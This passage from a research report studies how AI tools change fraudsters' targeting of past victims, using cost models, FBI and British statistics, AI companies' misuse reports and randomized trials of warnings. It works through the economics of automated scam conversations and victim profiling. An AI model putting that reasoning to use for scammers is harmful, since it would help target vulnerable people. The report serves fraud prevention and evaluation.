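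The third row assumes that people are as likely to pay at the fourth approach as at the first, which favors the fraudster. If the chance halved with each approach, a fraudster working by hand would contact each past payer once and stop. A fraudster working by machine would stop after seven approaches to a past payer and two to a stranger, because the next approach would bring in less than 20 cents on average. Past payers would then make about 990 payments and strangers 1,500, so the repeat share would be 40%.

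The choice of targets also depends on the size of the payment. At these response rates, a $20 conversation with a stranger is profitable only if the payment exceeds $20,000, and a 20-cent conversation only if it exceeds $200. AI should therefore change the choice of targets most in frauds between those amounts. In frauds of about $25, like the sweepstakes letters, even 20-cent conversations with strangers would lose money. They would be profitable with past payers, who have a one-in-twenty chance of paying, whereas $20 conversations would not have been. People who have answered fraudulent letters for years might therefore start getting calls instead.

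### Why fraudsters told unbelievable stories

Even before AI, fraudsters could contact people by spam email for almost nothing, but answering those who replied took much more work. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this difference to explain why fraudsters kept telling stories about West African riches that most readers found comical.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, treats the fraudster as running an imperfect test for victims. A true positive is a target who pays, and a false positive is one who takes up effort and yields nothing. When potential victims are rare, the effort spent on false positives uses up the profit. Herley shows that if the share of potential victims in the population falls tenfold, the number a fraudster finds can fall a thousandfold. A ridiculous email reduces the problem because skeptics delete it, leaving the most credulous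 to reply.

In another invented example of what happens when the conversation becomes cheap, a fraudster sends a million emails, and each person who pays sends $500. A far-fetched story gets 200 replies, and 10% of them lead to a payment. A believable story gets 10,000 replies, and 1% of them lead to a payment.

| Story | Replies | Payers | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.20 a conversation |
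|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 200 | 20 | $6,000 | $9,960 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 100 | −$150,000 | $48,000 |

A fraudster who relies on human staff would lose heavily by telling a believable story. With a machine, the believable story earns almost five times as much as a far-fetched one, so the fraudster no longer has a reason to put skeptics off. Stories will probably become more believable, and their victims more ordinary.

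More believable stories would also change the repeat rate. Suppose 60% of the people who fall for a far-fetched story would pay again, but only 20% of other victims would. A far-fetched story that catches 20 people then produces 12 repeat victims, while a believable one that catches the same 20 and 80 others produces 28. The number of repeat victims more than doubles, but the repeat rate falls from 60% to 28%. The 62% in the seized mail-fraud files came from people who had answered fake prize notices and psychic letters, so it may be too high for victims of more plausible frauds.

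Fraudsters may lose more than labor on a false positive, which weakens the argument. A skeptic who replies can also report the phone number, the website or the account that receives the money. If those reports hurt them more than the conversations do, fraudsters will keep repelling skeptics even when conversations take almost no labor. Believable stories also don't prove that AI is responsible, because *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams* already described these frauds in 2015 as increasingly targeted and therefore believable to more people.

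OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, probably in Cambodia, that used AI to screen potential victims. The network advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men, and the advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of relationship he wanted and sent him on to Telegram, where human operators worked alongside automated messages. Like Herley's ridiculous email, the chatbot could separate men who were seriously interested from those who were only curious at almost no cost, but the network still used people for much of the persuading.

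### How much fraud already uses AI

The Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for about a fifth of these complaints and 71% of the losses. People who gave their age as 60 or over filed 14% of the complaints and lost 39% of the money.

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, which can make the count too high or too low. The count could include someone who invested in a fake company that claimed to trade with AI, even if people wrote every message, but it would leave out someone who talked to a chatbot for a month without realizing it. The FBI thinks many cases are missed this way, because investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion in total and only $632 million of that was in complaints that mentioned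 AI.

In Britain, the City of London Police (2026) reported that victims identified AI in 956 reports in 2025–26, up from 193 a year earlier. Losses in these reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, or from about £6,200 to £10,000 per report. Some of the increase may come from the switch to a new reporting service, Report Fraud, during the second year, and some from victims having heard more about AI. Even so, the National Assessment Centre (2026), which assesses serious crime for the British government, thinks the fraud threat likely grew from 2023 to 2025.

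Neither the American nor the British count shows how many of these victims had lost money before. The FBI warns that some people file more than once, but treats this as a source of duplicate complaints, not as a sign of repeat victimization. It also gives each complaint only one crime type, so someone who lost savings to a fake investment in March and a fee to a fake lawyer in June could appear as two unrelated complaints. The City of London Police unit that supports fraud victims does count repeats, but they were only about 0.2% of the victims it telephoned, and never more than 80 people in a quarter. Because that figure is so small, AI could raise the true rate of repeat fraud considerably without changing it much.

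The most widely repeated comparison of returns comes from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* that operations with visible payments to sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million, compared with $719,000 for other operations. They also received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89, and had median daily revenue of $4,838, compared with $518.

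These figures fit the cost model, but they don't show that AI caused the difference. Large, well-run operations probably buy more of every tool, including AI. By the same kind of comparison, Burns Koven's figures show that operations that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building fake websites, took in 688 times as much money as regular scams, and buyers of bulk social media accounts took in 238 times as much. It is implausible that buying a kit would multiply an ordinary fraudster's revenue by 688. The comparison group also includes fraudsters who use AI, because many buy the tools through ordinary payment channels that Chainalysis can't see. This would make the measured gap too small, whereas the difference in size between operations would make it too large.

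The AI-linked operations had about nine times the daily revenue and about nine times as many daily transfers, so they seem to have received more payments rather than larger ones. This is only a hint, because the comparison mixes a median with an average. More payments would be a simpler explanation for the higher takings than Burns Koven's suggestion that AI is making frauds more persuasive.

### First contact: more people who have never paid

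Frauds that depend on conversation, such as romance, investment and impersonation fraud, are forecast to reach many more people who have not lost money to fraud before. Through 2028, the number of first-time victims per thousand bank customers should rise faster in these frauds than in card fraud, where the criminal usually doesn't need to talk to anyone. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives the reasoning. A trained person had to keep up each conversation for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many people a network could target at once, and generative AI removed that limit.

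There are good reasons to doubt this, since conversation may not have been what held fraudsters back. OpenAI's investigators judged that a fraud's success depends heavily on how it reaches people, however much AI it uses. The fake dating agency seems to have found its audience through paid advertising on social media, which AI doesn't make cheaper. Some frauds also reached many people easily without any AI conversation. Burns Koven describes a phishing kit called Lighthouse, whose users put up about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days and drew in more than a million potential victims.

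Human conversation may also be cheaper than the example assumes. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, some of whose workers appear to have been trafficked. If an operation holds people in debt bondage, it pays far less than $20 for a conversation, so AI saves it less. The same network used ChatGPT to make advertisements that recruited "chatters" and offered flights, meals and accommodation. An operation that could run every conversation by machine for a few cents would have little reason to fly people in, so at least one large network was still some way from doing that in 2026.

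Earlier reports from the same company are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found criminals adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. In *Scam operations* (2025), networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria used ChatGPT for scripts, translation and replies to victims. These reports cover only people whom the company caught using its products. A fraudster running an open model on rented computers could be using AI in much more advanced ways without appearing in any of them.

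The forecast is wrong if the number of first-time victims grows no faster for conversation-based fraud than for card fraud as AI use spreads. The share of repeat victims is a poor test because it also depends on how often fraudsters return to people who paid.

### Faster and more frequent returns

A fraudster with human staff contacts a past victim again when someone has time, while a machine can do so the same afternoon. In the halving example, a machine would make seven approaches where a person would make one. The forecast is that, through 2028, fraudsters will contact victims sooner after a loss and more often in the following 90 days, and that both measures will change more for victims than for similar people who haven't paid. Without that last comparison, a general increase in fraudulent messages would look like increased targeting of past victims.

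Competition among fraudsters could add to the effect. The National Assessment Centre reports that criminals are lowering the barriers to entry for fraud. If ten fraudsters have copies of the same victim list, none of them gains by leaving a victim alone, because the other nine will keep calling.

The fake dating agency is evidence against the forecast. Its mentors pressed each man to make a series of growing payments, ending with a large one that the scammers called the "kill". Once he had sent as much as he could, they blocked him and closed the case. They had ChatGPT produce daily reports with an estimated kill value for each target. This value corresponds to the amount in the model, which was close to zero after the last payment, however likely the man was to believe another story.

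This suggests a narrower forecast, in which repeat approaches increase most after losses that are small compared with what the victim has, as in the mail frauds. After a loss that takes someone's savings, fraudsters are more likely to wait until the victim has money coming in again, or to ask for something other than savings, such as a loan or the use of the victim's bank account.

Current evidence can't show whether AI-enabled fraud is producing more victims or more payments per victim. Chainalysis's 35 transfers a day could come from 35 people who each paid once or from five people who each paid seven times. Researchers could try to count the payers, because the public ledger shows which address sent each payment, but thousands of customers of one exchange may pay from the same address. The network that OpenAI described in July 2026 ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation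 frauds at the same time. It could easily have tried a second story on someone who had stopped answering the first, though OpenAI describes no case of this.

The forecast is wrong if scam contacts to victims increase no more than those to matched non-victims, or if the median time to the next contact doesn't shorten. Phone companies and email providers have much better records for this test than banks do, because most scam contacts don't end in a payment.

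### Messages written around the earlier loss

Tailoring a message is worthwhile for a fraudster when it brings in more than it costs. Suppose it raises everyone's chance of paying $500 by a fifth. For past payers, the chance rises from 5% to 6%, which is worth $5 per approach. For strangers, it rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, which is worth 10 cents. If an employee spends $5 worth of time tailoring each message, the fraudster breaks even on past payers and loses $4.90 per stranger. If a machine does it for a cent, the fraudster gains $4.99 per past payer and 9 cents per stranger, a difference of about 55 times. The fraudster also knows more about past payers, since a victim list can show what they paid, when, and in response to which story.

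A growing share of repeat approaches should therefore refer to the victim's actual earlier loss. This should appear first in recovery scams. In 2025, the FBI counted 10,516 recovery scam complaints involving cryptocurrency, about one in every 17 cryptocurrency complaints. Reported losses were $1.4 billion, or about $133,000 per complaint, but the FBI notes that these may include losses from the earlier fraud, so the total may overstate what recovery scammers took. The number of complaints is more useful as an annual count of one kind of repeat victim, because nearly everyone who reports a recovery scam has already lost money once. The FBI could also report how many of these complaints mention AI.

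OpenAI's clearest example of AI being used to defraud people who had already been scammed is an operation it named "False Witness". The scammers, again probably in Cambodia, invented at least six law firms, posed as real attorneys and set up a website imitating the Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT to produce fake bar association cards and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking help. But they most often asked it to translate messages to and from victims, including replies in American English or in the style of a lawyer.

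That operation shows AI helping to defraud people a second time, but it does not show AI tailoring the scam to each victim. The scammers posted advertisements and social media content that any fraud victim might answer, and OpenAI mentions no victim list. Victims identified themselves by responding, as they do in online support groups. If the same promise to recover losses works on all victims, a fraudster gains little by knowing how much each one lost. A caller who knows too much may even raise suspicion, particularly since the FBI now lists such knowledge as a warning sign.

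There is better evidence that criminals use AI to study individuals. Anthropic (2025) found someone using its Claude model to analyze logs from malware that steals data from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each victim had visited into categories, ranked the victim's interests by how often they visited, and built a profile. Anthropic describes the result as a way of prioritizing victims. However, the user was showing it off on a Russian-speaking criminal forum, and Anthropic gives no figure for money lost because of it. The same report describes a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, that had more than 10,000 monthly users, but nobody knows how many of them defrauded anyone.

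Consumer agencies could test the forecast that fraudsters will tailor messages to past victims by asking recent victims to forward every suspicious message for six months, then measuring the share that contain something only the first fraudster would know. The forecast would be wrong if that share stayed flat through 2028. Even if it rose, tailored messages might work no better than generic ones, and checking that would require records of who paid.

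### People who resemble or know a victim

Near repeats in fraud can come through resemblance or through social ties. Herley's paper describes a problem with using resemblance. When victims are rare, a fraudster must distinguish them accurately from everyone else to find enough of them to make money, but can learn to do that only by finding many of them. Cheap approaches can solve this problem. In the first example, a million approaches would cost $20 million by hand but $200,000 by machine. The machine approaches earn back their cost and leave the fraudster with a record of 1,000 people who paid and 999,000 who didn't. Epsilon used the same kind of data for look-alike targeting, but needed a pool of other companies' customer records to get it.

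The low cost of each approach also weakens the case for choosing targets at all. If the fraudster's software picks out the 100,000 people in a million strangers who include half of the future payers, each has a 0.5% chance of paying, which makes an approach worth $2.50. The remaining 900,000 each have a chance of about 0.056%, which makes an approach worth 28 cents, still more than the 20 cents it costs. A fraudster with no limit on contacts would therefore approach everyone, and the victims would look like the population. Only a fraudster short of something else, such as advertising money, working phone numbers or accounts to receive payments, would concentrate on people who resemble past victims.

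So near repeats through resemblance should increase most where contacting people stays expensive. If OpenAI's investigators are right that reaching people matters so much, this includes a good deal of online fraud. The fake dating agency used advertising keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining" to reach men interested in luxury. It was looking for people who resembled an imagined victim, and a fraudster with a list of real victims could do better.

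The main doubt is whether fraud victims can be predicted. *Risk factors for advance fee fraud victimisation* reports that earlier research found demographics alone can't reliably predict who becomes a victim. If so, software that matches people on age, sex and region will find no more victims than chance would. But criminals now analyze data that go well beyond demographics. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case unrelated to fraud in which someone used Claude to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people whom financial stress, separation from their families or disillusionment might make open to an approach. Anthropic links this person to Chinese state security with low confidence. A fraudster would want much the same list. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so this one shows what is possible but not how common it is.

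A bank or platform could test the resemblance forecast by recording the behavior of each fraud victim, such as the advertisements they clicked or the groups they had joined, and checking whether similarity to earlier victims predicts who is defrauded next. The forecast is wrong if similarity predicts this no better than age and region do, or no better in 2028 than it does now.

Fraud can also spread from a victim to the people they know. An AI system that has someone's messages, contacts and voice can impersonate that person to relatives and friends, which used to take a skilled mimic. The forecast is that frauds against a victim's contacts will become more common in the weeks after a criminal takes over the victim's account. This is the least certain of the forecasts. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in 2025 losses from "distress" scams involving AI, in which a cloned voice imitates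 a relative in trouble. That was about 0.6% of all AI-related losses. Many of those calls may have used recordings from public social media, so they had no earlier victim and weren't near repeats. A family that has just been through one fraud may also be more suspicious of the next call, and fraudsters who prefer isolated victims will find few relatives to call.

If the shuffling test is applied to contact lists and shows that frauds against people who know each other are no closer together in time than expected by chance, social ties don't spread the risk.

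### The missing repeat data

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often victims of AI-enabled fraud and victims of other fraud lose money again. The forecasts about returns, tailoring and near repeats therefore rest on the cost model and a handful of cases. A clean comparison may not be possible for much longer. Burns Koven expects that virtually all scams will soon use AI to some degree, which would leave no group without it to compare against. Records from 2024 to 2026 are the best baseline available, if organizations keep them.

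AI companies have some of the most useful data. The scammers behind the fake dating agency had ChatGPT write status reports that identified each victim, the staff assigned and the money still to extract. These reports are the nearest modern equivalent of the seized mail-fraud databases, and they don't depend on victims noticing that AI was used. If the police could match such reports against earlier fraud complaints, they would learn how many of the targets had lost money before, and whether those people had higher kill values. They could also check what happened to all the targets over the following year. OpenAI says it shares indicators with the authorities, but it is unclear whether these include victims' names, and privacy law might limit their use.

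Experiments on AI-written phishing only partly help to forecast whom AI-enabled fraud will target. They typically send volunteers one simulated message and count the clicks, which helps to estimate how likely people are to respond at first, but not how likely they are to pay. Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure whether people change a stated opinion, which is even further from sending money. Neither design shows how people respond to repeated approaches.

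A better design would follow consenting volunteers, some of whom had lost money to fraud before, for several months and send them a series of harmless simulated frauds. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to receive either generic messages or messages that used details from their past. The most valuable result would be how fast the response rate falls from one approach to the next. In the invented example, past payers made two-thirds of the payments after four approaches each when the response rate stayed constant, but only 40% after seven when it halved with each approach.

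## Testing whether protecting past victims works

A program for past victims can look successful even if it has no effect, because most people who lose money to fraud don't lose more in the next few months. When the US Postal Inspection Service mailed repeated warnings to households that had paid mail fraudsters, 77% of them did not send money again in the following four months, compared with 71% of similar households that got no warning. Only the six-point difference can be an effect of the warnings. Criminologists had the same problem when they first tried to protect burglary victims.

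### Protecting burgled homes in Kirkholt

In 1985, burglars struck about a quarter of the roughly 2,280 homes in Kirkholt, the Rochdale estate where British research on repeat burglary began. In 1986, previously burgled homes were over four times as likely to be burgled as the rest. The prevention project there had little money, so it protected homes that had just been burgled.

*The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project* (Forrester, Frenz and colleagues, 1990) describes how the team protected victims. About half of the burglaries involved cash from coin-fed gas and electricity meters, so the fuel companies replaced these meters in victims' homes. Workers strengthened the doors and windows that burglars were using and marked valuables with the owner's postcode. They also asked the six or so nearest households to watch the burgled home (a "cocoon watch") and offered those neighbors better security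 too. Pease notes that one joiner could do the carpentry, because jobs came in only as fast as burglaries occurred. A bank that protected recent fraud victims would have a similarly steady workload.

Police recorded 526 burglaries on the estate in the year before the project and 223, 167 and 132 in the three years after it began, a fall of about 75% by the third year. Repeat burglaries fell to zero within five months.

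Burglary also fell in the rest of the police subdivision, by 24% between calendar years 1986 and 1989. Over the same period, Kirkholt went from 512 burglaries to 145. If it had followed the subdivision's trend, it would have had about 389 in 1989, so the actual number was 63% lower than expected. The fall in the surrounding area is also evidence that Kirkholt's burglars had not simply moved there.

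Nobody disputes that burglary fell, but the causes are contested. Some critics credited general improvements to the estate. Pease replies that a later analysis found the decline tracked the protection of burgled homes more closely than it tracked the improvements. Others accepted that the project worked but attributed its success to a single measure, usually the new meters or cocoon watch. The burglary records give some support to the meter explanation. Before the project, burglaries peaked on Wednesdays and Thursdays, when thefts from coin meters also rose, and that peak disappeared once most of the coin meters were gone.

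Forrester and colleagues concede that they can't separate the effects of the measures, because they chose to prevent burglary by any means available. They say the community activity that the project set off may have caused the fall in burglary. Their first evaluation also didn't find convincing evidence that repeat burglaries had fallen more than other burglaries, but this was hard to show because the project protected neighbors as well as victims. A bank that introduced payment delays, warning calls and new phone numbers for victims all at once would have the same trouble deciding which to keep.

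### Later burglary projects

Many places copied Kirkholt. In a 2012 review for the Swedish National Council for Crime Prevention, Farrell and three other criminologists examined 31 evaluations of attempts to prevent repeat victimization, 22 of which concerned home burglary. For 27 of the projects, they could compare the change in crime with the change in a comparison area, as in the Kirkholt calculation above. On average, crime fell by about 15% relative to the comparison areas, and by 17% in the home burglary projects. Crime fell in 19 of the 27 projects, but the fall was statistically significant in only four.

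Repeat crimes appeared to fall much more, by an average of 60% in the nine projects that measured them. But these projects typically didn't measure repeats in a comparison area, so some of that fall could have happened anyway.

The projects that reached more of the eligible victims tended to do better. A straight line fitted to the 12 studies with suitable data suggests that a project has no effect until it reaches about a fifth of eligible victims. The line fits loosely, and Farrell's group warns against taking it literally. Many projects had trouble reaching victims because staff left, agencies failed to communicate or householders refused the measures.

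The most important finding for fraud is that advice and education for victims often didn't work. Most protection for fraud victims is advice, which helps only if the person acts on it, unlike a stronger lock. The closest equivalents of a lock are delaying large payments and intercepting checks in the mail.

### Warning the neighbors

Researchers later tested near-repeat protection with randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets the protection. Police in Birmingham, England, ran a trial in 46 neighborhoods from September 2012 to March 2013. In half of them, officers visited each burgled home and its eight nearest neighbors. They gave the victim timers, door and window chimes, a light that imitates a television, and a sticker with the silhouette of a guard dog. The neighbors got smaller packages. In all, 5,140 households took part.

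CrimeSolutions' *Operation Swordfish*, a profile on the US Justice Department's program-rating site, rates the program ineffective and reports no significant difference between treated and untreated households in burglaries or in the time until the next one. College of Policing's *Operation Swordfish*, a summary of the same trial from the professional body for police in England and Wales, reports "a very modest positive effect" that was clearer in low-crime areas. The two descriptions are compatible, since a real effect can be too small for a trial to tell from chance. The packages were also much weaker than Kirkholt's new locks and meters.

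A trial in Baltimore County, Maryland, and Redlands, California, tested the effect of information alone. After a burglary, a computer randomly assigned the zone within 800 feet to get visits from uniformed volunteers or not. The volunteers gave residents prevention tips and offered a security check, or left a tag on the door if nobody was in. *Interrupting 'Near Repeat' Burglary Patterns* (Amendola, Groff and Taniguchi, 2018) reports results for 190 zones that got visits and 185 that didn't.

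In the two weeks after the first burglary, there were two more burglaries in the visited zones and ten in the others. The difference was not statistically significant in either place, nor was there a significant effect over four, eight or twelve weeks. The visits may have worked, but 12 burglaries in 375 zones were too few to tell. Groff and Taniguchi (2019), in *Using Citizen Notification To Interrupt Near-Repeat Residential Burglary Patterns*, conclude that there was limited evidence of a reduction. They list delays in discovering burglaries among the trial's limitations, and fraud usually takes longer to discover.

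The results of both trials eased the common worry that warnings frighten people. Residents in Birmingham became more aware of burglary but not more afraid of it, and in the American survey 86% of respondents in Baltimore County and 88.5% in Redlands were no more concerned than before. But fewer than 10% of the Americans invited to take the survey responded, and the most anxious residents may have been among those who didn't.

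### The Postal Inspection Service trial

The best test of protection for past fraud victims avoided the shortage of repeat crimes, because people who pay mail fraudsters often pay again. If suspected fraudsters can't show that they are honest, the Postal Inspection Service returns the envelopes it has intercepted, unopened, to the people who mailed them, with a yellow "Return to Sender" sticker. Langton and colleagues took the 2,857 households whose envelopes inspectors had intercepted between July 2021 and January 2023 and randomly divided them into three groups.

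The control group got its money back with the sticker and nothing else. A second group also got one letter, which explained that inspectors had stopped a payment to a criminal operation and that the recipient's details might be on a list that fraudsters trade. The back of the letter gave tips on spotting fake prize letters. The letter avoided the word "victim" because earlier research had found that the word can threaten people's self-image and make them reject the message.

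The third group got the same letter with a brochure inviting the reader to become a "Fraud Fighter" and share advice with others. Four more mailings followed at two-week intervals: a flyer about postal inspectors with a magnet, a newsletter with victims' stories and a crossword, a brochure about the criminals and what they did with the money, and a thank-you card with a bookmark. The researchers had interviewed former victims and tried the drafts on 30 people. Two of those interviewed in the first round thought victims would have stopped sooner if they had known the money was going to criminals.

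The first mailings went out on 20 March 2023. From 25 March to 26 July, inspectors continued to intercept envelopes, and the researchers checked whether any came from households in the trial. This let them observe real payments without relying on victims' memory or honesty.

After removing addresses where mail was undeliverable, the researchers had 2,253 households. In the control group, 219 of 766 (28.6%) paid a fraudster again during the four months, compared with 200 of 763 (26.2%) sent one letter and 170 of 724 (23.5%) sent repeated mailings. *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* (Langton, DeLiema and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, gives a p-value of 0.029 for the difference between repeated mailings and no mailings. If the mailings had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time.

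The evidence for the single letter is much weaker. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the letter and control groups about 30% of the time. It would produce a difference as large as the one between one letter and repeated mailings more than 20% of the time. So the trial is fairly good evidence that repeated mailings are better than nothing, but not that they are better than one letter.

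### How many households for each one kept from paying

About 20 households had to receive the repeated mailings to keep one from paying again (1 divided by the difference between the two groups' repeat-payment rates, 0.286 − 0.235). Of every 20 households, about 14 would not have paid again anyway, and five paid despite the mailings.

| Households | Control group paying again | After one letter | After repeated mailings | Households sent repeated mailings per household kept from paying |
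|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,253 | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% | 20 |
| Long-term victims (1,682) | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% | 17 |
| Recent repeat victims (297) | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% | 78 |
| New victims (274) | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 42 |

Long-term victims are households that also appear in the seized databases of mail-fraud customers. Recent repeat victims don't appear there, but inspectors had intercepted more than one of their envelopes, while new victims had sent only one.

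These figures are imprecise. The results are consistent with a true reduction of 0.7 to 9.6 percentage points, so the number of households per success could be anywhere from 10 to 150. The figure of 42 for new victims is based on eight households paying again in the control group and six after repeated mailings. Chance could easily produce a difference of two households, and the results don't rule out that the mailings did harm. The researchers had expected warnings to help new victims most, but the trial was too small to show whether they were right.

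Relative reductions can also make the same result sound larger. The full report describes the fall from 28.6% to 23.5% as a 17.9% reduction, which is correct. Langton and DeLiema's summary for adult protective services workers, *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign*, puts the reduction in risk at 22%. They may have used the odds of paying, which fell by about 23%. A manager deciding how many letters to send needs the absolute reduction, which is about five percentage points.

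The mailings may have reduced the number of payers by a larger percentage than the number of payments. Among long-term victims, 17.7% of the control group paid exactly once in the four months, compared with 11.7% of those who got repeated mailings, but 13.9% of each group paid twice or more. The simplest reading is that the mailings stopped some households from sending an occasional check and did little for those that paid every few weeks.

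If so, the saving over four months was small. A program would send 100 pieces of mail, five to each of 20 households, to stop one household from paying, perhaps only once. Payments in the seized files averaged about $29. The mailings would be worth far more if that household stayed away from fraudsters for years, but the trial couldn't measure this.

### Weaknesses of the trial

The researchers had planned for 10,000 addresses but got only 2,857. Mail fraud declined during the pandemic, and the Postal Inspection Service struggled to fill a contractor's post at New York's JFK Airport, where much of the interception took place. With about 750 households in each group, a trial has only about a 60% chance of detecting a real reduction of five points. For an 80% chance, it would need about 1,150 in each. To detect an effect as small as the single letter's apparent 2.4 points, it would need about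 5,500 in each, more than even the original plan would have provided.

The follow-up period was also short. The plan was to monitor payments for six to twelve months, but the JFK contractor left soon after inspectors sent the July data, and nobody could supply more. The last repeated mailings went out in early May, so the monitoring overlapped with the campaign and continued for only about two and a half months after it. The results can't show whether the mailings taught people to resist fraud or just reminded them for a while.

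Several problems would make the warnings look less effective than they were. The researchers didn't know when victims had mailed their envelopes, so some of the payments counted in late March may have predated the warnings. Some households had probably last paid more than a year before the letter came, which is late if the risk is highest soon after a payment. In a follow-up survey, only 31% of respondents in the one-letter group and 36% in the repeated-mailings group remembered the letter. The report's text gives the share who remembered it as about 60%, but its table shows that this is roughly the share who did not.

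The way the researchers excluded households could also make the warnings look more effective than they were. They dropped any address from which mail had come back, which removed 186 households from the control group, 190 from the one-letter group and 228 from the repeated-mailings group. Households that were sent more mail had more chances for some of it to come back. The repeated-mailings group lost 42 more households than the control group, and if a little over a third of those 42 had paid again, the main result would not have been statistically significant with them included.

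The study also tested more than one comparison. A standard correction for comparing three pairs of groups would have lowered the threshold for significance to 0.017, and the p-value of 0.029 would have missed it. The researchers registered their predictions before the trial, so they didn't search through many results for one that worked. But another trial should repeat the finding before anyone treats it as settled.

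The results by age, race and marital status are unreliable, because the researchers had those details only for the 562 households that answered the survey. Among them, 38% of the households that got repeated mailings paid again, compared with 34% of the control group, which is the reverse of the overall result. Households chose whether to answer after the warnings went out, so respondents in the two groups may no longer be comparable. These figures are therefore a poor basis for choosing whom to warn.

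Finally, interception shows only payments mailed to addresses that inspectors already knew about, so a household that switched from mailing checks to giving card numbers to telephone callers would count as a success.

### Warning calls and interrupted frauds

In *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers*, Scheibe and colleagues (2014) tested telephone warnings with people who had lost money to fraud before. Callers warned some of them about one scam and others about a different one. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant who had worked as a telemarketer called both groups and tried to sell them a mock version of the first scam.

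Both warnings made people less likely to accept the offer. People warned about that exact scam were more likely to refuse outright rather than just express doubt, but this advantage faded between two and four weeks after the warning. The warning about a different scam did not lose its effect in the same way. A bank might therefore warn a recent victim about the scam most likely to come next, such as an offer to recover the lost money, and add a more general warning that will last longer. The test is limited because someone who agreed to a mock offer on the telephone might still not have sent any money.

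Since January 2024, FBI agents in Operation Level Up have looked for people who seem to be paying cryptocurrency investment fraudsters and warned them while the fraud is still going on. By January 2025, they had notified 4,323 people, 76% of whom had not known they were being defrauded. The FBI estimated that the operation had saved them about $285 million, or roughly $66,000 each.

The share who didn't know is persuasive evidence that the calls gave people information they lacked. The savings figure is much weaker because it depends on a guess about how much more these people would have paid. Some would have run out of money, and others would have discovered the fraud when they tried to withdraw their supposed profits. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many would have stopped paying anyway.

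The FBI could create a comparison group without refusing help to anyone. When agents have more names than they can call in a week, they could call people in random order and record what each person sends to the fraudsters before and after the call. If they had 600 names and could call 100 a week, they could compare what the first 100 people send after their calls with what the 500 still waiting send during that first week. Agents could still move anyone about to make a large transfer to the front, as long as they left those people out of the comparison.

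### AI warnings and call screening

No published randomized trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether AI warnings or AI call screening reduce how much past fraud victims pay. The mailed-warning trial is the best model for such a trial because it compared similar people and counted their payments.

A bank could test an AI assistant that asks customers about unusual payments before they go out. It would randomly assign customers who had reported a fraud in the previous week to receive either its usual advice or the same advice plus the assistant. It would then compare how much money each group lost to fraud over the next year, counting losses the same way for both. Customers who ignored the assistant or switched it off would stay in their original group, because the result should reflect that some people won't use it. Leaving them out would compare the most cooperative customers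 in one group with everyone in the other.

Call screening needs a similar trial, because a tool's accuracy doesn't show how much money it saves. Suppose a past victim gets 20 fraudulent calls a month and a tool blocks 95% of them. The victim then hears one, but if fraudsters with automated callers respond by making 200 calls, the victim hears ten. In a trial with a few thousand customers, fraudsters would have no reason to change their methods, so the tool might do better in the trial than it would once millions of people had installed it. A bank could check for this by repeating the trial after the tool had spread, or by switching it on in some regions before others. The trial should also count the genuine calls that the tool blocked, such as those from a hospital or the bank itself.

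### A checklist for testers

1. Choose the comparison group at random, and give it the normal service rather than nothing. Assign whole households if members share a telephone or an address, since a warning to one may reach the others. Count everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including those who never opened the letter or answered the call. Change one thing at a time, or use enough groups to separate the measures.

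2. Measure what people do. The best outcomes are payments, and the amounts paid, from records that the victim doesn't have to supply. Choose one main outcome and one follow-up period before the trial starts. Report the share of people who paid again in each group, the number treated per person kept from paying, and the range of results that chance could explain.

3. Check whether the effect fades. Keep counting for at least a year, measure time from the last warning rather than the first, and report the results month by month. Some of the treated people could then get a reminder, chosen at random, to show whether the effect comes back. The tester should also secure the outcome data for the full period in advance, so that one vacant post can't end the trial.

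4. Look for losses in other channels. If five people in every hundred stop mailing checks but three of them start paying by telephone, only two are better off, and the number treated per success rises from 20 to 50. A bank can add up losses across its cards, checks and transfers, but it will need surveys or other organizations' records to find losses elsewhere.

5. Measure distress in the comparison group too, since anyone who has just lost money may be distressed without any warning. Count people, not answers. In the mailed-warning survey, embarrassment made up about 10% of the feelings that respondents ticked, but about a quarter of the people who answered had ticked it. Many more felt concern about future fraud, and about 85% said they would want another alert if it happened again. Testers should also arrange help before the first call. Operation Level Up had referred 42 people for suicide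 intervention by January 2025, and a bank that tells someone their savings have gone needs a trained person ready to take over the conversation.

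## Deciding where to concentrate defensive AI

An organization with a limited budget for defensive AI can spend it on recent first-time fraud victims, chronic victims, people who resemble or are linked to victims, or everyone. The evidence supports spending most of it on past victims and reaching them soon after a payment. This approach prevents much more loss in some frauds than in others, and it doesn't help people who have never lost money to fraud.

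### Four groups to protect

Banks often hear about a first loss before anyone else does. Ipsos interviewed 56 victims for the Home Office's *Understanding the cyber crime and fraud victim journey* (2025), and they typically reported the crime to whichever organization seemed most likely to refund them. Apart from the money, their main worry was that criminals would target them again, so many should welcome an offer of protection.

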